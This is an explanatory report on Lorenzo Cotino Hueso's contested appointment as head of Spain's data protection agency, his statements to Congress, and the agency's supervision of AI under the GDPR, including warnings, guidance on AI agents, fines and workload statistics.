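# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso as president of Spain's data protection agency, and the agency's AI agenda

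## The agency, the two laws and how Cotino was appointed

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a Spanish constitutional lawyer, has been president of the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), Spain's data protection authority, since February 2025. The agency's authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is limited to systems that process personal data, which fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2024 a second EU law, the AI Act, has set rules for AI systems themselves. Spain set up a separate body with that law in mind, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA).

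### The AEPD and its powers

The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018. It covers almost any handling of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Whoever handles the data needs a legal ground, must tell people about it and may collect no more than their purpose requires. These rules apply whatever technique is used, so a hospital that runs patient records through a diagnostic model falls under the same regulation as a clinic that keeps them in a filing cabinet. The AEPD's authority over AI is therefore older than any EU law on AI.

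Each EU member state must have an independent authority to enforce the GDPR. Organic Law 3/2018 governs Spain's authority, the AEPD (consolidated text in Spain's official gazette, BOE, 2018). Article 44 makes the AEPD an independent administrative authority, a type of public body that takes no instructions from the government. The agency draws up its own budget and represents Spain on the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators agree on common interpretations of the GDPR. The Basque Country, Catalonia and Andalusia have their own authorities, which mainly oversee the public sector in their regions.

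The organic law refers back to the GDPR for the agency's powers and adds some detail. Inspectors may demand documents, examine computers and software on site, and require an organisation to run the programs under investigation. They need consent or a court's authorisation to enter a home. The agency can issue a warning (*advertencia*) when a planned use of personal data is likely to break the law. Once the processing has begun, it can reprimand the organisation, order changes or the deletion of data, and suspend or ban the processing. A ban may well harm a firm more than a fine if its product depends on the data. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

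The president can order a preventive audit of a whole sector and then issue directives that the sector must obey. The president can also issue circulars on how the agency will apply the law. These bind everyone once they are published in the gazette.

Much therefore depends on the president, who issues the agency's decisions and may not delegate infringement proceedings to the deputy. Anyone contesting a decision goes straight to the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid. The president's term is five years, renewable once, and the government can end it early only for serious breach of duty, incapacity, incompatibility or a conviction for an intentional crime. In the first three cases, removal requires the same parliamentary majorities as appointment.

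### What the AI Act adds, and why Spain has AESIA

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI systems whether or not they process personal data, and its requirements are stricter for riskier uses. Article 5 prohibits some practices, including building face databases by scraping images from the internet and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. These bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, seventeen days before Cotino's hearing in Congress.

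High-risk systems are a much larger group. They include AI for hiring, credit scoring, border control and assisting judges, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Act allows them, but their providers must manage the risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act sets lighter duties for chatbots and deepfakes, mostly disclosure, and few requirements for most other systems.

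Each country designates market surveillance authorities to check that these rules are followed. The term comes from product safety law, and the authorities' job resembles that of toy or machinery inspectors. They can demand an AI system's documentation, test the system, and order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. The Act sets the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

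Software that ranks job applicants can fall under both laws. The AEPD can ask what legal ground the employer has for feeding CVs into the program and whether the applicants know about it. A market surveillance authority would check whether the developer examined the training data for bias and whether a recruiter can overrule the ranking. A regulator with one of these powers does not automatically have the other.

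The Act leaves each state free to give the new work to an existing regulator or to create one. Spain created AESIA, whose statute the government approved in August 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. There is a reasonable case for a specialised body, since much of the Act concerns technical testing and product documentation, and some AI systems process no personal data at all. But in the hearing that Congreso de los Diputados (2025) recorded, the deputy Moro Almaraz, of the conservative Partido Popular (PP), called AESIA a shell and asked Cotino whether Spain had been right to move so far ahead. AESIA comes under the ministry for digital affairs, whereas the AEPD takes instructions from no ministry. When Cotino took office, Spain had not yet settled which of the Act's powers each agency would have.

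### Cotino's career

Cotino came to the post after almost thirty years at the University of Valencia, where he has held a chair in constitutional law since 2017, according to the AEPD's *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Francisco Pérez Bes, appointed president and deputy* (2025). From 2000 to 2019 he also sat as a substitute judge on administrative cases in the High Court of Justice of the Valencian Community, with more than a thousand judgments by his own count. He had also served ten years on the region's transparency council, which handles disputes over access to public information. He advised the Spanish administration on compliance with the AI Act and on its sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies test their systems against the rules, and did similar work for companies under agreements with the university. He also coordinated a thirty-eight-author treatise on the Act and had directed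 privacy matters since 2020 at OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory of AI's social and ethical impact.

### The selection that the Supreme Court annulled

Cotino's predecessor, Mar España, became director in July 2015 for a four-year term. Her term ended in 2019, but she stayed on as acting director for more than five years. Her successor would be the first chosen under Organic Law 3/2018, which replaced the old system with a public call for candidates, an assessment of their merit and a vote in the Justice Committee of Congress.

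The first attempt to appoint a president went wrong before the formal process began. The Socialist-led government and the PP made their preferred candidates public in October 2021, according to Carlos Flores Juberías, a deputy from the right-wing party Vox, who spoke at Cotino's hearing. The candidates were Belén Cardona, a professor of labour law who held a post in Valencia's Socialist-led regional government, and Borja Adsuara, a digital law consultant who had served under PP governments. The official call for candidates was not published until a month later, in BOE's *Orden JUS/1260/2021, de 17 de noviembre* (2021).

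Candidates needed a university degree and two years of professional experience in data protection. A committee of five would assess them. Two of its members were the secretary of state for justice and an under-secretary from the Presidency ministry. The Ministry of Justice proposed the other three: a Supreme Court judge, an experienced data protection lawyer, and either the head of a regional authority or a former head of the AEPD. The committee could put forward up to three names for each post.

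Hay Derecho, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for the rule of law, appealed against these terms in December 2021. It pointed out that the lawyer on the committee needed ten years' experience, while a future president needed two. It also objected to the lack of a scoring scale, to the political appointees on the committee, and to the use of lists of three candidates when the agency's statute referred to a single candidate. In January 2022 the justice minister refused to suspend the process because the foundation had not shown any irreparable harm, and left the merits of the appeal for later (Ministerio de Justicia, 2022).

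On 22 February 2022 the Council of Ministers, Spain's cabinet, sent Congress two shortlists of three candidates, which appear in BOE's *Orden JUS/133/2022, de 26 de febrero* (2022). Cardona was on the list for president and Adsuara on the list for deputy. Ricard Martínez, another Valencia law professor, was also on the list for president, and Flores credited him with taking the matter to court.

On 24 May 2022, the Supreme Court annulled the cabinet's decision. In the extract reproduced in Gamero Casado (2022), *Tribunal Supremo*, the judges saw a clear sign that the decision was "vitiated at the root". They found only the "mere appearance" of a selection process, at the expense of the claimant's fundamental right to compete for public office on equal terms. Gamero Casado sums up the defect as a pact, made before the call, on the appointments. The case was not fully contested, because the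 State's own lawyers conceded it and the public prosecutor did not oppose them.

The ruling struck down the two shortlists but left open what should happen to the competition. According to BOE's *Orden PJC/720/2024, de 12 de julio* (2024), the court decided in September 2022 that the process should resume from the call, with a new deadline and one name for each post. Hay Derecho's reading therefore prevailed on the shortlists, while the other rules stayed the same. The order reopened applications nearly two years after the court's decision and gives no reason for the delay.

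### Two proposals

The justice minister, Félix Bolaños, appointed a new committee in October 2024 through the Ministerio de la Presidencia's *Orden por la que se nombra a los miembros del Comité* (2024). Manuel Olmedo, the secretary of state for justice, chaired it. The other members were an under-secretary of the same ministry; Ángeles Huet, a Supreme Court judge; Unai Aberasturi, the head of the Basque data protection authority; and Luis Ignacio Vicuña, a former director of the judiciary's documentation centre. Cotino later described it to Congress as a technical committee. That description fits most of its members, but senior government officials held two of the five votes, one of the features Hay Derecho had criticised in 2021.

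The committee approved the final list of applicants on 13 November, as Ministerio de la Presidencia (2024) certified. Cotino said "almost a dozen" colleagues were candidates, while Flores counted ten men and three women for the two posts together. The committee chose Cotino after reading the CVs and interviewing him. The Socialist spokesman at the hearing said the decision was unanimous.

On 23 December 2024 the Council of Ministers proposed Cotino as president and Antonio Troncoso Reigada as deputy, in an agreement published a month later in BOE's *Orden PJC/28/2025, de 21 de enero* (2025). Troncoso was a constitutional law professor at Cádiz and had run Madrid's former data protection agency, according to Iberian Lawyer's *Lorenzo Cotino nominated head of Spain's Data Protection Agency*. The cabinet ended España's tenure the same day through BOE's *Real Decreto 1323/2024, de 23 de diciembre*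 (2024), so the agency had no confirmed head for two months.

Troncoso then withdrew. Congress treated the proposals for both president and deputy as lapsed, and the government had to submit them again, according to BOE's *Orden PJC/110/2025, de 5 de febrero* (2025). The order does not explain why Troncoso withdrew or why Congress also dropped Cotino's name. Congress may have done so because Article 48 of the organic law refers to a single proposal covering the president and the deputy, so losing one name would leave it incomplete. At the hearing, members of Congress from the PP and from the left-wing alliance Sumar complained of poor communication with the candidates.

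The new proposal, made on 4 February 2025, kept Cotino and replaced Troncoso with Francisco Pérez Bes. Pérez Bes was a partner in a digital law consultancy and had been secretary general of INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, from 2014 to 2019.

### Two ballots

Both candidates appeared before the Justice Committee on 19 February 2025, and the committee then voted on them together. Before the speeches, the chair, Francisco Lucas Ayala, explained that ratification on the first ballot required three fifths of the committee, or 23 votes. If the candidates fell short, a second ballot would follow immediately, requiring 19 votes from at least two parliamentary groups.

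The chair wrongly called this second threshold a "simple majority". Article 48(3), in BOE's text, requires an absolute majority, and the 2021 call repeats the rule. A simple majority means more votes in favour than against, however many members abstain. An absolute majority means more than half of all members, so abstentions and absences make it harder to reach. The chair's figures, 23 and 19, do fit the law, but only for a committee of 37. Three fifths of 37 is 22.2, which rounds up to 23, and the smallest whole number above half of 37 is 19.

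The first ballot gave 19 votes in favour and 14 abstentions, four votes short of the requirement. The second, held moments later, gave the same result, but the proposal passed because 19 votes was the minimum needed in that round. Since nobody voted against it, the proposal would have passed easily under a true simple majority rule.

It is harder to establish who abstained, because the Congreso de los Diputados recorded the totals without names or parties. Flores had praised both candidates but announced that Vox would not vote, in protest at the other groups' refusal to negotiate with it. This is consistent with the totals, since 33 of the committee's 37 members voted. The Socialist spokesman had asked for votes in favour, and the speakers for Sumar and the Basque party EH Bildu had backed Cotino's candidacy. Moro Almaraz also praised Cotino's record but did not say how the PP would vote.

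Six days later the cabinet completed the procedure. BOE's *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (2025) appointed Cotino president of the AEPD for a term that runs until February 2030, and BOE's *Real Decreto 143/2025, de 25 de febrero* (2025) made Pérez Bes deputy.

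## What Cotino told the parliamentary committee

At the hearing on 19 February 2025, Cotino had fifteen minutes to present his programme and seven more to answer six parliamentary groups. He made firm commitments, mostly about running the agency, and many predictions and opinions, mostly about AI, according to the transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados. He could promise less on AI because the government and parliament would decide which AI Act powers the AEPD would get.

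### Staff and complaints

Cotino began with the agency's workload. He told the committee that it had 248 staff, the same number as when it received 2,000 complaints in 2008 and 6,000 in 2012. He said complaints had since reached 24,000 and were growing by 40 per cent a year, which was congesting the whole agency. In his opening speech he spoke of reorganising the staff and raising the productivity of a team he already considered very productive, but he did not ask for more money.

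The agency's own figures are less alarming. The AEPD's annual report, *Memoria anual 2024*, published after Cotino took office, gives 21,590 complaints for 2023 and 18,855 for 2024, a fall of 13 per cent. Cases sent by other European authorities and those the agency opened itself bring the 2023 total to only 22,348. The 40 per cent figure probably refers to 2023, when complaints rose by about 43 per cent. The agency had also grown, from 186 posts in 2018 to 252 at the end of 2024, although 27 of those were vacant.

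Cotino was still right that the agency was falling behind. In 2024 it resolved 96 complaints for every 100 that arrived, so the backlog grew. Part of the fall in new complaints came from an online form that tells people what evidence they need before they file. According to the AEPD, cases were also getting harder. Preliminary investigations took 20 per cent longer than the year before, while the inspection department grew from 103 people to 106.

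### The promised plan

The agency's statute gives a new president six months to draw up a strategic plan, and Cotino promised to move faster. He had spent months reading the agency's annual reports and European studies of the GDPR's first six years. But he warned that documents do not always reflect reality, so he would start by learning from the staff how things stood. He and the deputy would then write a draft and take it to civil society, the professions and the public bodies the agency supervises. He mentioned as models the best authorities in the EU and the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator.

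The final plan would have measurable indicators and a procedure for updating it. Francisco Sierra, the speaker for Sumar, later urged Pérez Bes, the candidate for deputy, to choose the agency's own indicators rather than copy Silicon Valley's. Pérez Bes agreed and invited proposals. Neither candidate named an indicator or a target, so deputies could not yet judge what would count as a good result.

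Cotino also said the agency would have to adapt or, if necessary, enlarge its technology unit, and work with universities and research centres on how new technologies can comply with data law. He wanted to find out why courts ruled against the agency in about a fifth of cases. He also wanted to improve the agency's free compliance tools, which he considered especially useful to small firms. Some of them needed attention. In 2024 people opened ValidaCripto, a tool for checking encryption, 3,492 times but completed only 65 questionnaires, by the agency's count.

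Jon Iñarritu of EH Bildu and Josep Pagès of the Catalan party Junts asked what part the regional authorities could play in the European Data Protection Board. Pagès also asked what would happen when a regional authority and the AEPD disagreed. Cotino promised to study Germany's approach, since the Bavarian authority was handling the case of Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises, but he did not offer the regions a seat. He said he would pay attention to what the other authorities decided, but he thought that differences could be productive, as they can be among US states, and he praised the Catalan authority's advanced criteria on health data.

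### The AI work Cotino expected

Cotino's firmest claim about AI was that the AEPD already had authority over any processing of personal data with AI, which was existing law. He added that compliance was difficult in such a complex technological field.

He predicted that AESIA would not receive all the new supervisory tasks under the AI Act, and that many would probably end up with the AEPD if it had the "muscle" for them. He thought it "almost unavoidable" that the AEPD would have to act on facial recognition and on police and border uses. In a chapter for Fundación Ramón Areces' *Derecho y Tecnologías* (2025), written while he was still a professor, he had explained that supervision of biometric identification by the police, in migration control or in the courts would go to the data protection authorities competent in those fields, which in some cases could be the AEPD. The prediction therefore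 had a basis in the Act, at least for biometrics, but the figures on staff and complaints gave reason to doubt that the AEPD had the capacity to do the work.

Similarly, he said the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, was outside the agency's remit, but the agency could still oversee how platforms handled personal data. He offered to cooperate with AESIA and with the competition authority, the CNMC, which has its own powers over platforms.

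At the end of the speech, Cotino said that people should not see the AEPD as an obstacle to technological innovation. He said it had to apply the law but should also guide new technologies towards the public interest. It would be hard to hold anybody to that aim, but it matches what he had written before. In the Fundación Ramón Areces chapter, he argued that the law should protect the development of AI as well as contain it. He expected something close to a "right to AI" to emerge, which would oblige public authorities to use AI in fields such as health and education. The chapter also discusses at length errors, bias and systems that nobody fully controls.

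He described what encouragement might involve only for health data. Spanish law already made it easier to reuse such data for research, and a new EU regulation on health data would require special offices to give researchers data in pseudonymised or otherwise protected form. He said this had not yet been put into practice. He wanted to see it applied but left open how much the AEPD could do.

### Whether Spain created AESIA too early

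María Jesús Moro Almaraz of the PP made the most direct objection on AI. She doubted that Spain should have created its "shell" of an agency so early, because the technology was changing very fast and the geopolitical situation was extremely difficult. The agency, AESIA, had announced the start of its work only days before the hearing.

Cotino defended the decision, saying that Spain would stand out as "first in the class" and that this was no bad thing for a country to be known for in AI. But he criticized the law for guaranteeing the independence of data protection authorities but not that of AESIA. Since AESIA's work would touch on fundamental rights, he suggested that Spain should perhaps consider legislation to guarantee its independence.

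He had been blunter in the Fundación Ramón Areces chapter, where he concluded that AESIA did not fully meet the standards of independence in the AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Its statute promises autonomy and "technical independence", but a secretary of state, a political appointee, presides over it, and its director depends on that person. Cotino thought AESIA needed stronger guarantees because so much of the supervision would be concentrated in one body, though he also gave reasons not to worry too much. The bodies that inspect lifts, vehicles and toys are not independent either, and this has caused no serious trouble. AESIA was also unlikely to rule on individuals' rights, and the most sensitive areas, policing and justice, would go to the AEPD or to the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges.

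Cotino's own account supports Moro's objection more than Cotino acknowledged at the hearing. He noted in the chapter that the original AI Act proposal did not require market surveillance authorities to be independent, and that this requirement was added later. Spain approved AESIA's statute before the Act was final, so it fixed the agency's structure without knowing the standard the agency would have to meet.

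Cotino was more worried about gaps between the agencies. He told Moro that their powers would not be entirely clear, and that the greatest danger was that some powers would belong to no agency. He added that the work would need resources, but did not ask for them directly. Moro raised the gaps again with Pérez Bes, describing "extremely dangerous black holes" between AESIA, the AEPD and the cybersecurity institute INCIBE. She was also concerned about the cost of so many bodies, and asked whether the strategic plan should begin by mapping them and proposing a sensible division of work. Pérez Bes agreed that somebody had to define each authority's powers in practice. He did not promise that the AEPD would propose how, and the agency could not have settled the question alone.

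### Regulation, prevention and collective harm

The Socialist speaker, Martínez Salmerón, had read two of Cotino's academic pieces and asked where AI legislation should go next. Cotino answered that Europe was perhaps regulating too much. He said there was a race for innovation and "we are winning the regulation race".

He nevertheless defended the preventive approach of data protection law, which requires organisations to take precautions before anyone is harmed. For an AI system that uses personal data, this can mean describing the whole operation, justifying the need for it and assessing the risks to the people concerned. In the Fundación Ramón Areces chapter, Cotino wrote that the AEPD had required such an assessment for almost every use of this kind since 2019. He told deputies that if organisations met these obligations, violations of fundamental rights would not normally occur, but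 conceded that the method was very expensive. These views are in some tension, because the precautions he favoured account for much of the regulatory burden. He did not say which rules Europe could do without.

Cotino then argued that the law overlooks collective harm. Lawyers are used to injuries that one person suffers and can take to court. New technologies, he said, often affect each individual too little for anybody to notice but affect society considerably. He gave the example of democracy, which technology is affecting even though it is difficult to identify which fundamental right has been violated.

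Suppose a platform shows millions of voters slightly more of the posts that make them angry. A court would ask each claimant what damage they had suffered, and very few could answer convincingly. Most would not know that the platform had done anything. Political debate could still deteriorate for everybody, including people who never use the platform and would have even less of a claim. In the chapter, Cotino quoted a comparison with environmental damage, which is also hard to assess one person at a time.

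Cotino proposed regulating with groups in mind and giving them ways to participate. The Fundación Ramón Areces chapter adds that authorities should assess the cumulative effect of a system's continuous operation as well as individual decisions, and that affected groups should receive specific information and have a say through civil society. Cotino also acknowledged that the law already offers some collective protection. A 2020 EU directive on collective consumer actions covers data protection, and claimants need to prove only that a company broke the rules, not that it was negligent or acted intentionally. The directive helps when a company spreads a small, unlawful harm across many people, but it helps much less when the harmful practice is legal, as may well be the case in the democracy example.

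The argument also matters for the AEPD's own methods, because the agency usually investigates only after somebody complains. In 2024 it received 18,855 complaints and opened 42 cases on its own initiative. A single complaint can lead inspectors to examine how a company treats all its customers, as the AEPD explains in its annual report, but a regulator that relies on complaints will tend to miss harms that no individual notices. One response would be to use the president's power to audit whole sectors, which Cotino did not mention at the hearing. He presented collective harm as a problem for legislation and made no commitment about how the agency would handle it.

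Moro had also asked whether social networks needed controls to protect vulnerable people, especially children. Cotino pointed out that the European Data Protection Board had just adopted guidelines on identifying minors online that followed the AEPD's proposals. He thought this battle would be very hard to win but was not lost. In his view, technology would not go backwards, and regulation could at best redirect or reduce the problems. He did not answer Moro's question about companies that use people's data to make unwanted sales calls.

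### AI in the courts

Martínez Salmerón also asked what part AESIA and the AEPD should play in supervising AI in the courts, given the separation of powers. Cotino did not answer directly. He said that he supported using AI to help judges make decisions, not just to manage cases, and that it could improve the justice system. He noted that the AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, but that regulating them implies that courts may use them. He made clear that this was a personal view, and said that the hearing was not the place for it and that a future president of the AEPD was not the right person to argue it.

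The judiciary has since taken charge of most of this. In January 2026 the General Council of the Judiciary issued an instruction on judges' use of AI. The instruction, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2026), refers to the council's own data protection directorate as the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI in the administration of justice, including biometric systems. According to the Spanish bar's summary, *NOTAS RESUMEN DE LA INCTRUCCION 2 26 IA EN LA FUNCION JURISDICCIONAL* (Abogacía Española, 2026), judges may use only tools that the justice administrations or the council provide, and the council checks the quality of those tools and audits them.

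## Supervising AI under data protection law

### The strategic plan

In July 2025, within the statutory six months, the agency launched the strategic plan that Cotino had promised Congress, as he recalled in a November 2025 talk (Cotino, 2026). The public could comment on a draft between 10 April and 11 May (AEPD, 2025). The agency's *Reuniones, encuentros y actos* lists 45 meetings and events connected with the plan. Cotino and the deputy, Francisco Pérez Bes, met Meta and Google. Pérez Bes also met Max Schrems, the privacy activist who founded the organisation noyb. Belén Cardona and Borja Adsuara, the two people at the centre of the selection that the Supreme Court annulled, attended separate meetings.

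The AEPD's *2025-2030 Strategic Plan of the Spanish Data Protection Agency* says that sanctions "often intervene too late to fully repair the damage", so the agency wants to do more to prevent harm. On AI, it committed to focusing on generative systems, autonomous agents, recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, especially where they affect children or older people. It would write guidance on the legal grounds for using personal data and on human oversight of automated decisions. It would also encourage public bodies to keep open registers of the AI they use on personal data, so that somebody applying for a benefit could check whether the office uses an algorithm.

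The agency plans to scan privacy policies, cookie settings and public code automatically for signs of widespread non-compliance. It also plans to let organisations try out new services in supervised tests, as far as its resources allow.

Neither candidate named an indicator of success at the hearing, and neither does the published plan. The plan has 45 objectives, which an internal document breaks down into more than 200 measures, each with a deadline, a responsible unit and indicators. For 2025 the AEPD planned 167 actions and used internal tasks as indicators of compliance. Such indicators can be used to check whether a unit finished a guide on time, but not whether anyone followed it. The AEPD again promised specific and measurable steps for 2026.

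### AI in the agency's own work

The plan commits the agency to an "AI first" policy in all its functions, "always with guarantees". The AEPD's *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos* (2025) then set rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The rules apply only inside the agency, which says they do not interpret the AI Act.

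The agency treats each application of AI to one of its procedures as a "use case". Examples include translating public documents, sorting complaints, flagging urgent ones and drafting decisions. An outside service such as ChatGPT is powerful and easy to use, but the agency cannot audit it and loses control over where the information goes. A model such as Llama or Mistral can run on the agency's own machines, at a higher initial cost. The agency prefers its own machines for personal or confidential information. It accepts an outside service only if its other aims would suffer without it and the supplier offers evidence of compliance beyond contractual promises.

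If the inspection department, for example, wants a tool that summarises complaints, its head takes the idea to the director of the technology division, who acts as the agency's AI lead. The AI lead analyses the risks, runs a trial, and recommends whether to use generative AI and, if so, on what kind of system. The technical and security leads then check that the proposal complies with the law, together with the data protection officer and the legal service where necessary. The head of inspection turns the result into a list of requirements and sends it to Cotino for approval.

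The general secretariat handles deployment. It plans how to install, test, maintain and eventually withdraw the tool, and what staff will do if it fails. Cotino approves these plans too. The secretariat then installs and tests the tool, reviews the results with the AI lead, and asks Cotino to make a third decision, whether to put the tool into use. It also lists the tool in an inventory, and staff may use only the systems listed there. Getting three approvals from the president for one summarising tool could be slow, so the policy allows simpler templates and shared paperwork for similar cases.

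Once a tool is in use, the AI lead proposes a review every year, after a serious incident, and when new threats appear. Internal or external auditors look at errors, legal compliance, security and cost, and can recommend changing or removing the tool, but Cotino again makes the decision.

No tool may by itself make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a tool supports decisions that affect fundamental rights, a staff member must check its output first. The agency must also assess whether staff have enough time to do this properly, which is sensible because an inspector with too many drafts to approve will probably read few of them.

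Much of this was still at the trial stage at the end of 2025. According to the AEPD's *Memoria anual 2025*, the agency had by then bought licences, trained staff, tested several uses and begun to buy servers for the riskier uses.

### Warnings before a system goes live

Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR lets the agency issue warnings about planned processing. Because the processing has not started, there is no infringement to fine, and a warning does not forbid the project. The organisation learns of the agency's objections while its plans are still easy to change, and if it goes ahead regardless, it can hardly claim later that it did not know about them.

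On 23 September 2026 the agency announced a warning to a company that was considering an AI tool for screening job candidates. According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis de currículums* (2026), the tool would analyse and score CVs and in some cases rank the candidates, both for recruitment and for internal moves. The company had told its staff that the tool was coming but apparently had not started using it.

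The agency accepted that such tools can make selection more efficient. Its first requirement was data protection by design and by default, under Article 25 of the GDPR. The company has to build safeguards into the tool from the first configuration, which might mean removing photographs and dates of birth from the CVs before the tool scores them.

The company also had to assess the risks to candidates and employees. If those risks could be high, it would need a formal impact assessment under Article 35 before starting. A tool that ranks people for jobs would very probably need one.

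Candidates and staff had to receive clear information about how their data was used and the tool's role in evaluating them. The agency's notice also covers human intervention. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. A recruiter who interviews only the ten highest scorers may formally make the decision, but no person has considered the other candidates.

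On 6 October, the AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two town councils about AI video surveillance projects. One project included facial detection or recognition. The other would detect people and vehicles and let operators search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, including by starting from a photograph.

Detecting a face only establishes that a picture contains one. Recognising it means matching it to a particular person, which involves processing biometric data, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits this unless an exception applies. The second project is harder to classify because a search for a woman with red hair and a green coat does not require facial recognition but could still let an operator follow one person across town.

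The agency told the councils that the availability of a technology does not justify using it. Each project needed a specific purpose and had to be necessary and proportionate. A council would have to show, for instance, that ordinary cameras could not solve the problem and that the benefit outweighed the intrusion on everybody who walks past. The agency also wanted councils to take data protection into account when deciding what to buy and how to configure it. Doing so before the purchase matters because a council that has already paid for facial recognition will find it harder to leave it switched off.

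The GDPR has another preventive procedure, but organisations rarely use it. Under Article 36, an organisation must consult the authority before starting a project if its impact assessment reveals a high risk that it cannot reduce. The AEPD received 20 such consultations in 2025, and 11 of them did not meet the legal conditions. The agency noted that organisations tended to want approval of their assessment, or even advice on their legal grounds, although the procedure is meant to deal with the remaining risks. Because so few organisations consult it, the agency often has to learn about a risky project in some other way before it can issue a warning.

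### Guidance on AI agents

Guidance can reach organisations whose plans the agency does not know about. On 18 February 2026, the agency published guidance on AI agents. It defines these as systems that use language models to fulfil an objective and adapt to circumstances, according to *AI agents and the processing of personal data* (2026), a summary by the law firm ECIJA. Another firm's summary, Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, explains that the agency wanted to show how data processing changes when a system plans, consults tools, has a memory and takes action, and was not ruling on a particular case.

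An AI agent that arranges business trips might read an employee's calendar, send passport details to an airline and remember that the employee asked for a wheelchair. A chatbot that only suggested flights would do none of this. The wheelchair request reveals something about the employee's health, and if the agent keeps it in memory, the information could turn up in unrelated tasks.

It can also be difficult to establish who is responsible. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the agency calls for a specific analysis of these roles when an agent uses other companies' services or is itself an outside service. The controller must design and document the data flows. In the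 travel example, the employer would need to know what the agent sends to the airline, the hotel and the model's supplier. This is difficult if the agent chooses its own tools, so the employer may have to limit which tools it can use.

The agency has also written for ordinary users. In April 2025, for example, it published a post on the risks of services that turn photographs into Studio Ghibli-style cartoons.

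### Fines and orders after the event

The AEPD's clearest punishments in 2025 involved biometrics. It issued its largest fine of the year, €10,043,002, to the airport operator AENA, which had tested facial recognition at several airports as a voluntary way for passengers to pass through controls and board. AENA used the system from October 2023 to June 2024. The AEPD found a breach of Article 35, on impact assessments. It confirmed the suspension of the system until AENA carries out a proper assessment, so facial recognition could return to boarding gates.

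The agency was stricter with the Universitat Internacional Valenciana, which required students to accept facial recognition and two cameras during remote exams, with no valid alternative. AI software continuously checked that the right person was sitting the exam. The agency fined the university €300,000 for processing biometric data when no exception to the general ban applied, and €350,000 because less intrusive methods existed. It considered that a specific law would have to authorise such monitoring, declare the prevention of academic fraud an essential public interest and set out the safeguards, so a better impact assessment would not have been enough.

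The agency has less direct power over developers of large AI models than over the airports, universities and employers that use AI in Spain. It investigated ChatGPT after complaints in April and May 2023, but closed the case because OpenAI's Irish company had become responsible for European users' data on 15 February 2024. Under the GDPR's rules on cross-border cases, Ireland's authority now leads on ChatGPT and the Spanish agency can only cooperate.

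### What Cotino wants to change

The university case depended on a law that does not exist. The agency can interpret the GDPR, but it cannot enact a statute where the legal system requires one. In its annual report, the AEPD complained that legislation was missing for some uses of biometrics and for the design and training of AI, especially in the public sector.

Cotino asked for clear rules on training AI with personal data at a meeting of privacy professionals in Madrid in May 2026, according to ECIJA's *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). Google, which trains AI models, helped organise the meeting. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text and images, many of which contain personal data. They can rarely ask everybody for consent, so they need another legal ground. It is also difficult to remove one person's data from a model after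 training. Clearer rules would help both developers and regulators, but a request for clarity leaves open whether the rules should be permissive or strict.

The agency is reconsidering its criteria for biometrics. In 2025 it began updating its guide, set up a working group on biometrics at work and studied the European Commission's "Omnibus" proposal to amend the GDPR and the AI Act. Data protection officers kept asking whether employers could use faces or fingerprints to record working hours. Employees find it hard to refuse an employer, so their consent is weak evidence of agreement. The agency is therefore working on safeguards that collective agreements should contain. The GDPR expressly recognises these agreements as a possible basis for processing sensitive data in employment, an option that does not exist for students sitting an exam.

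Cotino's view of human oversight is less conventional. At the same meeting in May 2026, he argued that AI will require more human control but that this supervision will itself have to be automated (apd.cat, *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control*, 2026). The practical case is strong because nobody can read every recommendation from a system that makes thousands an hour, but a second program could pick out the unusual ones for a person to examine.

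But the second program can also fail, and if it resembles the first, it may miss the same errors. A person who sees only the flagged cases would have no reason to suspect the others. Cotino's position is compatible with the agency's internal policy if automation helps staff decide where to look, but not if software replaces the human check on decisions that affect fundamental rights.

### Whether the agency can keep up

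The agency's workload grew sharply in Cotino's first year. The AEPD gives these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 21,590 | 18,855 | 30,931 |
| Complaints resolved | 20,391 | 18,132 | 23,361 |
| Complaints pending at year end | 4,906 | 5,629 | 13,199 |
| Cases opened on its own initiative | 50 | 42 | 14 |

The 24,000 complaints that Cotino mentioned to Congress do not match the number received in any of these years. He may have been counting the whole workload, since the agency began 2024 with 4,906 unresolved complaints and received another 18,855, a total of 23,761. He cannot have meant the 30,931 complaints of 2025, because the hearing took place in February of that year. That figure does support his warning about congestion, as it was an increase of 64 per cent, well above the 40 per cent he had given.

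The agency resolved more complaints than ever in 2025, with almost the same number of staff, but the backlog more than doubled. At that year's pace, clearing it would take almost seven months even if no new complaints arrived. Investigations took 55 per cent longer on average, but they were better chosen, since 62 per cent led to formal proceedings, up from 53 per cent. The agency had authorisation for new posts but could not create them because Spain had not passed a state budget.

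The number of fines also rose, from 281 in 2024 to 326. They totalled €48,108,765, according to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims* (2026), and the average rose by 17 per cent to €148,000. The AENA case accounts for about a fifth of the total. Without it, the average would have been around €117,000, lower than the year before, so the figures do not show that the agency has become harsher in general.

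The annual report puts fines for data breaches at almost €10 million, while ECIJA's *Cyber monday flash* (2026) puts them at nearly 40 per cent of total fines, or about €19 million. The higher figure is more plausible, because the breach cases that the agency describes individually add up to more than €12 million.

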